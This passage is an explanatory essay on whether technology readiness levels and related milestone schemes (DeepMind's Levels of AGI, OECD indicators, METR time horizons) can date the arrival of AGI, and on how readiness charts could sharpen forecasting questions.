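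### Milestone schemes that resemble the charts

The closest match to the Joint Research Centre's charts is *Levels of AGI*, which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It also has two dimensions, one separating narrow systems from general ones and the other ranking performance from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (better than all humans). *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) calls these dimensions breadth and depth, the words the Joint Research Centre's article uses for generality and TRLs.

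Depth means performance in Morris and colleagues' levels of AGI, but maturity in the TRL charts. Morris and colleagues put AlphaGo at level 4, above at least 99% of skilled adults, and Siri at level 2. Siri would rank higher on the TRL scale, because millions of people use it every day, while AlphaGo was a research program that played exhibition matches. Morris and colleagues also say that a system need not be in use to count as AGI. They compare their levels to the levels of driving automation, so the resemblance to the TRL charts does not suggest that their scheme was based on the charts.

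DeepMind's later framework moves further from readiness levels. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI on ten mental abilities, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing each result with those of a sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They add that such tests cannot replace testing a system in the work it will do, which is what a readiness assessment covers. They cite Martínez-Plumed only for a 2019 statistical method unrelated to TRLs.

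The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, rates AI on nine scales of five levels each in its AI Capability Indicators. Like the Joint Research Centre, it rates the state of the art instead of a particular product, orders the levels by difficulty, and relies on experts where no good test exists. Level 5 on all nine scales is a possible benchmark for AGI. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the Joint Research Centre's authors, wrote a chapter for an earlier volume of the same OECD project, so he may have contributed some of the ideas. But the OECD's levels describe human abilities such as language and creativity, and it does not refer to test environments or TRLs when explaining its method. The ratings date from November 2024 and do not include a forecast of when AI will reach level 5.

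*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) models its scale on an astronomer's ranking of civilisations by energy use. Like MLTRL, it has strict gates between levels, but it defines them numerically. A system counts as "self-improving AI" only if it keeps improving for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain. The next level, "Baby AGI", requires a system to sustain a project for at least 30 days.

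One study has used TRLs to assess past forecasts, though not forecasts of AGI. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) checked the accuracy of old predictions about the year 2020. It counted a prediction as correct if the technology had reached TRL 8 anywhere in the world, was sold commercially, or was in experimental use by armed forces. The study did not use TRLs to make forecasts.

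The charts have had a clearer influence on the rating of individual projects, where *RAIL* builds on them directly.

### TRLs assigned to AGI

Most people who work on AI readiness have declined to rate AGI. For example, Browne and Bailey's *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* excludes "speculative artificial general intelligence" from its defence framework, which is meant for assessing systems that armed forces might soon use.

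The foresight firm Envisioning, which tracks new technologies for companies and governments, is an exception. Its entry *Artificial General Intelligence* puts AGI at TRL 2 ("Theoretical") and AI software in general at TRL 8, but gives no evidence for either number. The entry describes current AI as narrow and lacking common sense, which was fair in 2020 but is out of date now that models can work on almost any subject.

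Other assessors could look at today's language models and defend different ratings for AGI, because the rating depends mostly on how they think AGI will be reached. One who regards the models as early versions of AGI could call them an experimental proof of concept, which would put AGI at TRL 3 or above. Another who thinks AGI needs undiscovered principles could argue for TRL 1.

The TRL 2 rating is also little help in predicting whether or when AGI will arrive, because it is compatible with very different forecasts. Envisioning says that estimates range from decades to never. Sarma and colleagues point out that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the main AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years.

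### Why a readiness level does not give a date

TRLs are ordinal, so they do not measure how long each step takes. If AGI is at TRL 2, it is seven steps from TRL 9, which would take three and a half years at six months a step or 35 years at five years a step. Past technologies do not show which pace to assume, since level 2 assistants took about two decades to get from research to the market and level 3 assistants took only a few years.

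METR's measure is in hours, so a forecaster can extrapolate it and later check the result, which is not possible for a move from TRL 4 to TRL 5. If the trend continued from a horizon of 27 hours, a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours, would be log₂(167 / 27) ≈ 2.6 doublings away. That is between nine and ten months at 3.6 months per doubling. The trend may not continue, and a model that finishes half of its month-long software tasks is not AGI.

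AGI also has no agreed operational environment. An assessor can inspect the conveyor belt where the bracket detector has to work, but the environment for AGI depends on the definition. Sarma and colleagues call AGI a family of related concepts and use a definition based on most economically valuable work, which could include nursing and plumbing. Davidson's definition covers only cognitive tasks but requires that the program cost no more than a person. A system could therefore be in daily use as AGI under one definition and at the laboratory stage under another.

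Even with a fixed definition, the requirement that a system do "virtually any task" is hard to test. A company could show that its system does 50 office jobs well and still leave hundreds untried. An assessor would have to decide how many jobs are enough, and the TRL scale has no rule for that.

TRLs are also based on the assumption that a technology matures more or less on its own, through the work of its developers, but language models raised the ratings of many technologies at once. AI may also speed up its own development. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and they note that OpenAI described a model it released in February 2026 as "instrumental in creating itself". If each generation of models helps build the next, later steps could take much less time than earlier ones, and a forecast based on past steps would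 give dates that are too late.

### What the charts could still add

The charts could still make AGI forecasts clearer, because anyone who fills one in has to say how broad a system they mean and what it has done outside the laboratory. Many disagreements about AGI come from leaving these things vague. Sarma and colleagues separate the stages of technical capability, deployment, and the transformation of society. The TRL scale covers the first two in more detail but not the third, since a technology can reach TRL 9 without changing society.

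In the AI Impacts survey, the median date for machines that can do every task better than people was 2047, but for machines that can do every occupation it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues say the second date is later partly because it requires economic deployment as well as capability, but both questions instructed respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Most of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording, since an occupation is made up of tasks. A question that named a generality level and a TRL would at least have left respondents less room to imagine different things.

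A chart could also supply intermediate milestones. Sarma and colleagues say the field has few forecasts with known outcomes, so nobody can tell which forecasters to trust. They recommend forecasting smaller steps on the way to AGI. For example, an AI bookkeeper might have generality levels for one company, any small company in one country, and any company anywhere. A forecaster might give a 60% chance that the second level will reach TRL 9 by the end of 2028. The outcome would be known by 2029, and over many such questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's 60% predictions should come true about 60% of the time.

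This would work only if the people judging the outcome could agree on the TRL. Townes's raters, working from short summaries, differed by almost two levels on average, which is enough for a correct forecast to be judged wrong. The question would therefore also have to specify the evidence required, for example that 1,000 small companies have used the bookkeeper for a full tax year and that their accountants corrected fewer than 1% of its entries.
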